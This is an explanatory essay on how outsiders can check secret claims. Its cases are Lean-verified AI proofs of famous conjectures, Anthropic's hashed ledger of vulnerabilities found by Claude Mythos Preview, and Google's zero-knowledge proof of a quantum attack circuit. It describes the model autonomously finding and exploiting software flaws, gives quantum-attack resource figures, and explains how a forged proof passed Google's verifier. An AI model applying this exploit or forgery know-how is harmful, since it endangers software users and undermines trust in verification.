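The kernel checks only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that it means the same as the informal one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a formal version mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. Any even number 2k is then the sum of 1 and 2k − 1, both odd, and Lean will accept a very short proof that is valid but has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

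Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, and the Lean files ran to about 17 million lines. In November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its main library, checked both the proof and the statement and certified the result within a day.

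The library contains its own formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's statement. Mathematicians then ran several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, to guard against a bug in Lean's kernel. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says they used an inert export of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code.

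These checks leave little doubt about the theorem, but they don't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. That may well be accurate, but the 17 million lines would pass the same checks no matter which of them found the ideas.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's announcement of 8 September had shown how much can remain in dispute after a proof passes checking. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can stop being smooth in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

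OpenAI said that an internal model, which it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI's paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a written proof and a formal one in Lean. About 10,000 copies of the model, working in parallel and exchanging messages, reached the result after 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. The formal proof is good evidence for the theorem, but because a different model worked on it, it isn't a sample of the secret model's work.

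The exact statement matters here as well, because "Navier–Stokes solved" could describe either of two theorems. TVP World explains that in OpenAI's proof a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording of the problem allows such a force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a paper that claims a breakdown with no force, which is a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the newer proof also depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released, so outsiders could not fully check it.

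Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's proof was technically correct. They had learned little from the 166-page manuscript, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University described as "not written for humans". Confidence in the result therefore rests largely on the Lean check. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved but experts still had to examine the proof. The institute's prize rules require publication in a journal, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

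The main dispute is over where the ideas came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem, and they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. In an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI said it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems.

Even a rumour can help, because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth running 10,000 agents on. A specific method would help much more. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's model can do if the company's denial is true, but if the agents started from someone else's method, part of the achievement belongs to those people. Checking the proof in Lean can't show which happened, since the same proof would pass either way. A full record of the agents' work might, but they exchanged 2.7 million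 messages on this problem alone, and OpenAI holds the record.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it did not name. It sorted them into 372 families of related results, which it described as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

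By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

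These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate because it includes only the errors people had found by then. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof.

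Checking a random sample would reveal more about the whole collection. By the spot-check formula, if a tenth of the unformalized results were wrong, careful referees checking 30 at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding no errors. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

The size of the collection makes secret human help implausible. A department of specialists might solve ten First Proof problems in a week, but a company is unlikely to be secretly employing enough mathematicians to settle hundreds of open questions in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Yampolskiy's SuperCAPTCHA relied on the same reasoning about volume, but these problems are much harder, and computers can check much of the work. If most of the results are correct, OpenAI almost certainly has a system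 that is very good at proving theorems.

It is less certain how far that system works alone. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But it did not publish the prompts, which could be anything from one sentence to several pages of expert hints. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. There were also exceptions to the usual procedure. For example, people edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function for readability.

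### Who chose the problems

OpenAI set the problems for the 722 manuscripts and decided which results were significant enough to publish, whereas in First Proof the verifier sets the problems. This matters because a theorem is easy to produce if one can choose it after finding the proof. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

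Famous open problems are much better evidence. Mathematicians stated them long before the model existed, and many people had tried and failed to solve them, so the prover could not tailor the question or copy a known solution. But the prover could still borrow most of the answer. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from the internal version of Astra on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

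The number of failures also affects what the successes show. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each solved problem but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answered one of them, the success rate was about 9%. That would be remarkable if the 4,000 were all well-known open problems, and less so if many were minor questions that nobody had seriously tried to answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders judge the difficulty of the whole set.

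OpenAI says it is working towards releasing the model but has given no date. Once the model is released, other people could run the same problems again, but success would be weak evidence because the proofs have been public since October, and the model may have seen them in later training or be able to find them online. New problems, under First Proof's conditions, would avoid this difficulty, but they would test the model that OpenAI sells. Unless OpenAI had published a hash of the weights beforehand, people would have only its word that this was the same model that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

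## Anthropic's ledger of hashed software flaws

A company can safely publish the proof of a theorem, but not a working attack on an operating system, because criminals could use the attack until everyone has installed a fix. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into software for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start fixing flaws before other people had similar models. Everyone else had to judge Anthropic's claims without using the model or seeing most of the flaws it had found.

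In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said they had found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws. Fewer than 1% had been completely fixed, so they described most of them only in general terms, which they acknowledged made some of their claims hard to verify.

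To hold itself to those claims, Anthropic published 15 hashes. Each covers one document, either a report on a flaw or a proof of concept, which is a small program or file that triggers the flaw. The list includes two attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and three flaws in cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. As of July it had not released any of the documents, which was within the limit for any flaw reported in April or later.

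Like any commitment, an unopened hash fixes a text without showing that it is true, and Carlini and colleagues note that the files "could be empty". Once Anthropic publishes the file behind a hash, other people can check whether the flaw is real. An ordinary report would allow the same check, but the hash also shows that Anthropic had the text by a certain date. Without that evidence, a company could wait for other researchers to publish flaws and then claim that its model had found them months earlier.

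### What the ledger reveals, and when

On 22 May, Anthropic extended the idea to a public ledger, which it publishes with a dashboard of totals. The ledger lists a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a small structured file. The file contains the finding's identifier, the project, a title, the type of flaw, its location in the code, a description and steps to reproduce the problem. It also contains severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm, the times when the flaw was found and the file was created, and a hash of any proof of concept. The fields follow a fixed order with no spaces between them, because an extra space would change the hash. Anthropic enters "null" for anything it doesn't know or doesn't commit to.

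| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the type of flaw and normally the hashed file |

A reader can then download the file, compute its hash and compare the result with the ledger.

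The disclosure window gives maintainers time to fix the flaw. The deadline is 90 days for reports that Anthropic sends in 2026. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027, and allows various exceptions. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported in June that ten findings were still sealed after the 90-day deadline. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

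The clock also starts only when Anthropic sends a report. An entry that it never reports has no deadline and could stay sealed indefinitely.

### The figures for November

Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026. They cover findings from the previous twelve months.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
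| Findings that those firms judged valid | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent directly | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 |

The counts combine Mythos Preview with several other Claude models, so they don't show how many flaws Mythos Preview found.

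The 94.2% applies to the candidates the firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings, so these are not a random sample, and the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. The firms also count a finding as valid if someone else had already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the same outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Entries in the ledger haven't necessarily had an outside check either. The ledger has 7,349 entries, but the firms judged only 6,009 findings valid, so there are at least 1,340 entries they did not confirm.

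### When Anthropic made each commitment

Readers have to trust Anthropic for the ledger's dates. In May, Anthropic presented the hashes as a way to prove that a finding existed and when Anthropic had committed to it, without revealing its content. By November, it had added a caveat that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

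One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), which describes a flaw in a data-compression library, illustrates the difficulty. According to Anthropic's timeline, the maintainers received the report on 27 March and the patch came out the same day. The commitment is dated 9 April, by which time anyone could have studied the patch and written a similar report, and the ledger did not appear until 22 May. The hash is therefore not evidence that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the patch. The maintainers can give better evidence, since they know when they received the report.

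In a later review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 opened findings whose patches predated Anthropic's reports. He also found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the reveal dates did not match the dates when the entries became public.

Outside timestamps would fix this with little effort. Anthropic could combine the hashes into a tree, as Yampolskiy's inventor could with image descriptions, and send the single hash at the top to an independent timestamping service. The service would sign it together with the time, without learning anything about the flaws. Anthropic could also print the top hash in a newspaper. To show later that an entry existed by then, it would reveal the entry and 13 further hashes, enough for a ledger of up to 8,192 entries.

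The dashboard includes a checksum of its data, but Anthropic publishes the checksum on its own site and could change it along with the data. A new timestamp couldn't confirm the older dates. The best evidence for those dates is any copy of the ledger that an outsider saved at the time.

### Withdrawn entries and the order of opening

Someone who wants to appear well informed can commit to many guesses, open the ones that turn out to be right and drop the others. Anthropic's rules make this harder to hide, because they require it to keep every hash and mark each withdrawn entry. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash, the date and the mark, and can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm. Anthropic may also have withdrawn it for an innocent reason, such as learning that the flaw was already known or editing the report, which produces a new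 hash and a new entry.

In his later review, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of its findings were valid. His comparison doesn't refute that rate, since entries can be withdrawn for harmless reasons and maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws in the ledger. But Anthropic later found that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made, and its total of reported flaws fell between October and November.

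Anthropic also decides which flaws to report first, and this affects the order in which entries open. Even if every opened entry were valid, that would be weak evidence about the sealed ones, because the company might have started with its most reliable findings.

### Whether an outsider could guess an entry

Anthropic's list of hashed fields does not include a random string, the usual protection against guessing. Some entries are short. In the file for the compression library, a title and one-sentence description make up nearly all the text, and the fields for location, technical details and reproduction steps are null.

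Two other fields probably still make guessing impractical. The identifier ends in eight characters that look random and seem to come from a set of 32, and Anthropic keeps it off the ledger until the window closes. The file also records its creation time to the second. Even an attacker who had every word of the text right would have to try

32^8 × 86,400 ≈ 10^17

combinations for each day on which Anthropic might have created the file. At a billion guesses a second, that takes about three years. A thousand such computers would need about a day, but they would have to start again for every change of wording. The attacker would gain little anyway, because anyone who can already describe the flaw word for word would learn only that Anthropic had described it too.

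This protection is a by-product of how Anthropic labels its files. Someone who learned an identifier, for instance from a maintainer's correspondence, would need only 86,400 guesses for each day and wording they tried. Adding 128 random bits to each file would prevent such guessing and take almost no effort.

### Whether the model found the flaws

If Anthropic opens an entry, its date is sound and the flaw is real, then Anthropic knew of the flaw by that date, but the hash doesn't show who or what found it. The card for the compression library credits Claude Mythos Preview, but the hashed file has no field for the model's name, so Anthropic could change that credit later without changing the hash.

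Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy discarded trivial findings. They say the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

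A verifier has only Anthropic's account of this. A human expert could have written the same reports, and the hashes would be the same. Thousands of confirmed flaws make a hidden team of experts less likely, as the 722 manuscripts did for OpenAI, but volume is weaker evidence here because security researchers have long found flaws in large numbers with fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes.

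Anthropic could add to each file the model's version and a hash of the complete record of its run. An auditor could then read some of the records, although a company determined to cheat could invent them.

### The sceptics and the outside evidence

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared the public evidence to a highlight reel. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, who wrote it, called for independent auditing and wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* was much harsher, complaining that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews and that no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding.

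The review figures have since resolved part of this. In April, the contractors' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of the 198 reports. By November, the firms had rated 1,868 findings and matched Claude's ratings exactly in 88.0% of them. Agreement was lower for the most severe findings. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%.

Maintainers have been more sceptical still. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and Claude doesn't have. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences and one was a real vulnerability.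 Five cases are too few to establish a general rate, but the assessment comes from someone Anthropic did not hire.

Patches are stronger evidence than ratings, because the maintainer has to accept that the flaw is real and change the code. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws. The findings had also received 733 public identifiers, 230 in the international CVE catalogue of software flaws and 503 as security advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Some findings have both. Maintainers need time to write patches, so the share of reports patched by then, 12%, is a poor measure of how many reports were right.

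Mozilla has since supplied the kind of confirmation that flyingpenguin found missing. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but its result is more direct evidence of the model's ability than a hash is, because Mozilla used the model itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps.

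Two other criticisms concern how unusual the ability is. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written 181 working attacks on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. flyingpenguin points out that nearly all of them relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The security company Aisle showed that small public models could detect some of the software flaws Anthropic had announced. But Aisle knew which flaws to test for, and recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

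Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so outsiders can now test it more easily. Good results from Mythos 5 would make the April claims more plausible but wouldn't show what Mythos Preview could do.

### Letting an outsider choose which entries to open

An independent auditor could check the sealed part of the ledger without waiting for every patch:

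1. Anthropic fixes the list of active entries and obtains an outside timestamp for it.
2. The auditor draws 59 entries at random, using numbers that neither side can predict or control, such as the result of a later public lottery.
3. Anthropic gives the auditor those 59 files and any proofs of concept in confidence. The auditor checks them against the hashes.
4. The auditor tries to reproduce each flaw and checks that it wasn't public before the commitment.
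5. The auditor publishes only the number of valid entries. Any entry that Anthropic refuses to open counts as invalid.

If 59 randomly chosen entries all prove valid, that shows with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the ledger is valid. If 5% of the entries were invalid, the chance of drawing 59 valid ones would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it would be lower if more than 5% were invalid. With 58 entries the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. Even if all 59 are valid, about 367 of the 7,349 entries could still be invalid.

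An honest company might well fail this test. If 94.2% of the ledger's entries were valid, the same rate as in the findings that the outside firms reviewed, the chance that all 59 sampled entries would be valid is about 3%. A test that used a larger sample and allowed some errors would be more useful. If the auditor opened 300 entries and found 283 valid, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 91% of the ledger was valid.

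The audit would put few secrets at risk. Opening 59 entries would expose 0.8% of the ledger to one more organisation, and the outside firms have already seen thousands of findings. One of those firms could do the audit, though an auditor that Anthropic doesn't pay would be more convincing. More importantly, Anthropic would no longer choose which findings the reviewer sees. The auditor would still learn how to attack 59 pieces of software, which a zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid.

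## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a secret quantum circuit

In March 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim that it had a quantum circuit for an attack, without revealing the circuit. A developer could make the same kind of claim about the capabilities of a secret AI model. Within about two months, a security company had forged a proof that Google's software accepted, and a French researcher had published circuits of about the same size. Outsiders could therefore compare Google's proof with open evidence, which is rarely possible for a secret AI model.

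The circuit is part of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems. A user's private key is a number k, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Computing the public key from the private key is quick. For secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, recovering the private key from the public key takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps by the best known methods. An algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would make this recovery feasible on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one.

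### The claim and the reasons for secrecy

A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory. The resources needed to run one depend mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical qubits that together correct errors. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it is resource-intensive on an error-correcting machine.

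In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs kept only one of the two numbers low. One used about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates, and another used about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits.

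Google's team had published its earlier attacks in full. This time it argued that a detailed design could help criminals or hostile states, and that the usual remedy for a software flaw, a secret report followed by a patch within months, would not work because replacing the cryptography of a whole blockchain takes much longer. But the team didn't want to keep quiet, because people who overestimate how difficult an attack would be may put off the change. Publishing figures without evidence was also risky, since a false alarm could damage the public confidence that a cryptocurrency's value depends on. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow its example.

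Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had intended to publish it openly. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he recalls that others questioned whether that was wise and that the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

### How the proof works

The proof concerns a smaller circuit that adds two points on the curve. These additions account for nearly all the computation in Shor's algorithm. Each addition has one right answer, so a program can check the circuit's output without human judgment. Google built the circuit from a restricted set of operations so that ordinary computers can simulate it efficiently, which they can't do for most large quantum circuits.

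Google ran the test inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and gave a certain output, without revealing the program's private input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. If the output is 5, the proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows two numbers with that sum, but doesn't reveal whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret input was the circuit:

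1. Google wrote a checking program and published it. The compiled program determines a verification key, a short string that ties each proof to that exact program.
2. Google gave the program the secret circuit as private input. The program computed the circuit's hash and included it in the public output, as a commitment.
3. The program used the circuit file as the seed for a second hash function, which generated 9,024 test inputs.
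4. It simulated the circuit on each input, compared the result with the correct sum and counted the gates.
5. It checked that the circuit stayed within public limits. The version with fewer qubits could use at most 1,175 qubits and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The version with fewer gates could use at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Both had a limit of 17 million operations in total.
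6. The virtual machine, called SP1, recorded every step of the run. It divided the billions of steps into pieces of about four million instructions, proved each piece and combined the results into one short proof.

SP1's ordinary proofs can leak information about the input, so Google wrapped its SP1 proof in a Groth16 proof, which doesn't. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof, an irony that Babbush and colleagues acknowledge.

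The number of test inputs looks excessive, since 459 random checks have a 99% chance of catching an error rate of 1%. But here the circuit file determines the questions, and the prover controls the file. A prover with a faulty circuit could make a trivial change that doesn't affect the calculation, get a new set of inputs, and repeat this until it found a set on which the circuit made no mistakes. With 459 inputs, that would take about 100 attempts. With 9,024, the chance that a circuit with a 1% error rate passes is

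(1 − 0.01)^9,024 ≈ 2^(−130.8),

which makes the search hopeless.

The search does work for circuits that fail less often. A circuit that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes about once in 8,300 attempts. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest that reused Google's test and in which entrants could search for lucky sets of inputs this way. Such small error rates make little difference to the attack, because Shor's algorithm tolerates some wrong additions, and an attacker can check the key it produces and try again.

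A prover could rule out the search by publishing the hash and then taking the test inputs from a later public lottery. If a circuit passed 9,024 tests chosen that way, a verifier could conclude with 99% confidence that the circuit's error rate was below about 0.05%.

### What Google proved and what it calculated

If the checking program is correct and the cryptography holds, the proof shows that Google has a circuit that matches the published hash, stays within the limits and passes its 9,024 tests. The cost of the whole attack comes from a formula:

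total Toffoli gates = 28 × (gates per addition + 3 × 2^16).

Shor's algorithm needs 512 additions for a 256-bit key. Handling 16 at a time reduces them to 32, and two known shortcuts remove four more. Each of the remaining 28 additions requires three lookups in a table of 2^16 entries. Counting the gates for the additions and lookups gives about 81 million for the first version of the circuit and 64 million for the second, under the 90 million and 70 million that Google announced. The full attack needs 16 more qubits than a single addition, for totals of 1,191 and 1,441. These steps come from published research, so other specialists can check them.

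The proof gives less direct support to the figures that attracted the most attention, because they also depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack. They assume that its control system reacts in 10 microseconds and add 50% for overhead, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. The machine could do half of the work before the public key was revealed, which would leave about 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a block of transactions, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through. Some other types of quantum computer operate a hundred to a thousand times more slowly.

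The public statement also reveals that the circuit does ordinary reversible arithmetic and that the attack handles additions in groups. Babbush and colleagues considered this disclosure harmless because other recent designs do the same.

### The forged proof

In April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. Google's verification software accepted the proof. The table shows the upper limits each proof certified.

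| | Google, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

No such circuit existed. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found errors in the checking program. One error kept the program from counting Toffoli gates, and his file contained almost six million of them. Another let it accept operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit of this kind cannot perform. The file added points correctly, but only as an ordinary calculation that would be useless in Shor's algorithm.

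The cryptography had worked as designed. The virtual machine correctly proved that Google's program had run on some file and printed those numbers. The fault was in the program, which could print false numbers. Google had turned off some of the programming language's safety checks, presumably, according to Trail of Bits, because every check adds to the computation needed to produce the proof.

This was a failure of soundness. The figure of 2^(−130.8) limits only the chance of a lucky set of questions, and the assumptions behind Groth16 rule out only a faked run of the program, so neither covers an error in the program itself. A badly worded Lean statement can mislead people in a similar way, but anyone can read the statement and its proof. A specialist who had seen Ryan's file would have noticed that it wasn't a quantum circuit, but the zero-knowledge proof kept the file hidden.

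Google corrected the program and issued new proofs. The revised paper of 17 April gives a new verification key, which rejects proofs made with the old program. Trail of Bits said the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims, and nothing suggests that Google had exploited them. But for two weeks, no one could have told from the original proof whether Google was being honest. The corrected program could contain more errors, though someone is more likely to find them because Google published the code. Ryan says he could find the first ones only because Google had released the simulator with good documentation.

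The hashes of the two circuits also changed in the revision, because Google had started to compute them differently. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same as before, but outsiders can't compare the files because they are secret. Google could have settled this with one more zero-knowledge proof, showing that the old and new hashes came from the same circuit.

### Open circuits of the same size

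On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match Google's circuits. Schrottenloher explained the design of two circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and released the code. The circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates for the whole attack.

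Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs, but to save time his simulation replaced some blocks of gates with the arithmetic they were meant to perform. Trail of Bits then built real circuits based on his design. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes running them gate by gate through Google's simulator on 9,000 inputs. One of the circuits stays below Google's limits for both qubits and gates. The contest that Long and colleagues describe went further.

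| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | Yes |
| Trail of Bits | 1,169 | 2.09 million | Yes |
| Best contest entry by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | Yes |

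The comparison with the contest entry is only approximate because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas the full attack selects it with a quantum lookup. Long and colleagues adapted the entry to work that way, which raised its requirements to 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. The adapted version gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs.

The open circuits confirm that the attack can take about as few quantum resources as Google had claimed, and this conclusion no longer depends on the virtual machine or the checking program. They don't show that Google had its circuits in March. The evidence that it did is the proof itself and Gidney's statement that Schrottenloher's key ideas are the same as his. In September, Long and colleagues still described Google's circuit as unpublished, so nobody outside Google could compare it with the hash.

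Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. The most resource-intensive step in adding points is a multiplication, and a few months earlier his team had published a way to do such multiplications in less space, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher combined the two papers, as anyone who read both could have done.

The contest gives some idea of how much progress the secrecy had prevented. It began on 30 May, and more than a hundred people took part, working with AI agents. Their entries used the central idea only after Schrottenloher's paper appeared a few days into the contest, so we cannot know how long they would have needed to find it themselves. By 26 July they had reduced the product of qubits and gates to half that of Google's lower-gate version. Luck with the test inputs explains little of this reduction, because when Long and colleagues retested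 a series of entries on a shared set of 50,000 inputs, almost all the answers were correct. Publishing the method did help other people reduce the computing resources the attack needs, as Google had feared.

### Whether the secrecy was worth it

The best argument for Google's approach is that it gave defenders a figure they could check, at a time when some people opposed publishing anything. An announcement without a proof would have met justified doubt. On a mailing list for specialists in quantum-resistant cryptography, Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked whether anyone had reviewed the attack independently, and said he usually distrusted claims whose authors withheld the details. The consultant Marin Ivezic replied that for such claims the proof was arguably stronger than peer review. The forgery undermined that argument two weeks later, because a referee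 might miss a miscounted gate in a circuit of 17 million operations but would be unlikely to accept a circuit with no Toffoli gates.

Another participant, Jeffrey Burdges, saw no real need for secrecy, because a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. He suspected the proof served to attract attention and give the team time to finish other papers.

Gidney himself now thinks the approach was a mistake and concludes, "We should just publish openly." He gives three reasons:

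- Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem. The contest, for example, was a direct response to Google's paper.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as may have happened with the rumours about the Navier–Stokes problem.
- The proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten if they want the secret.

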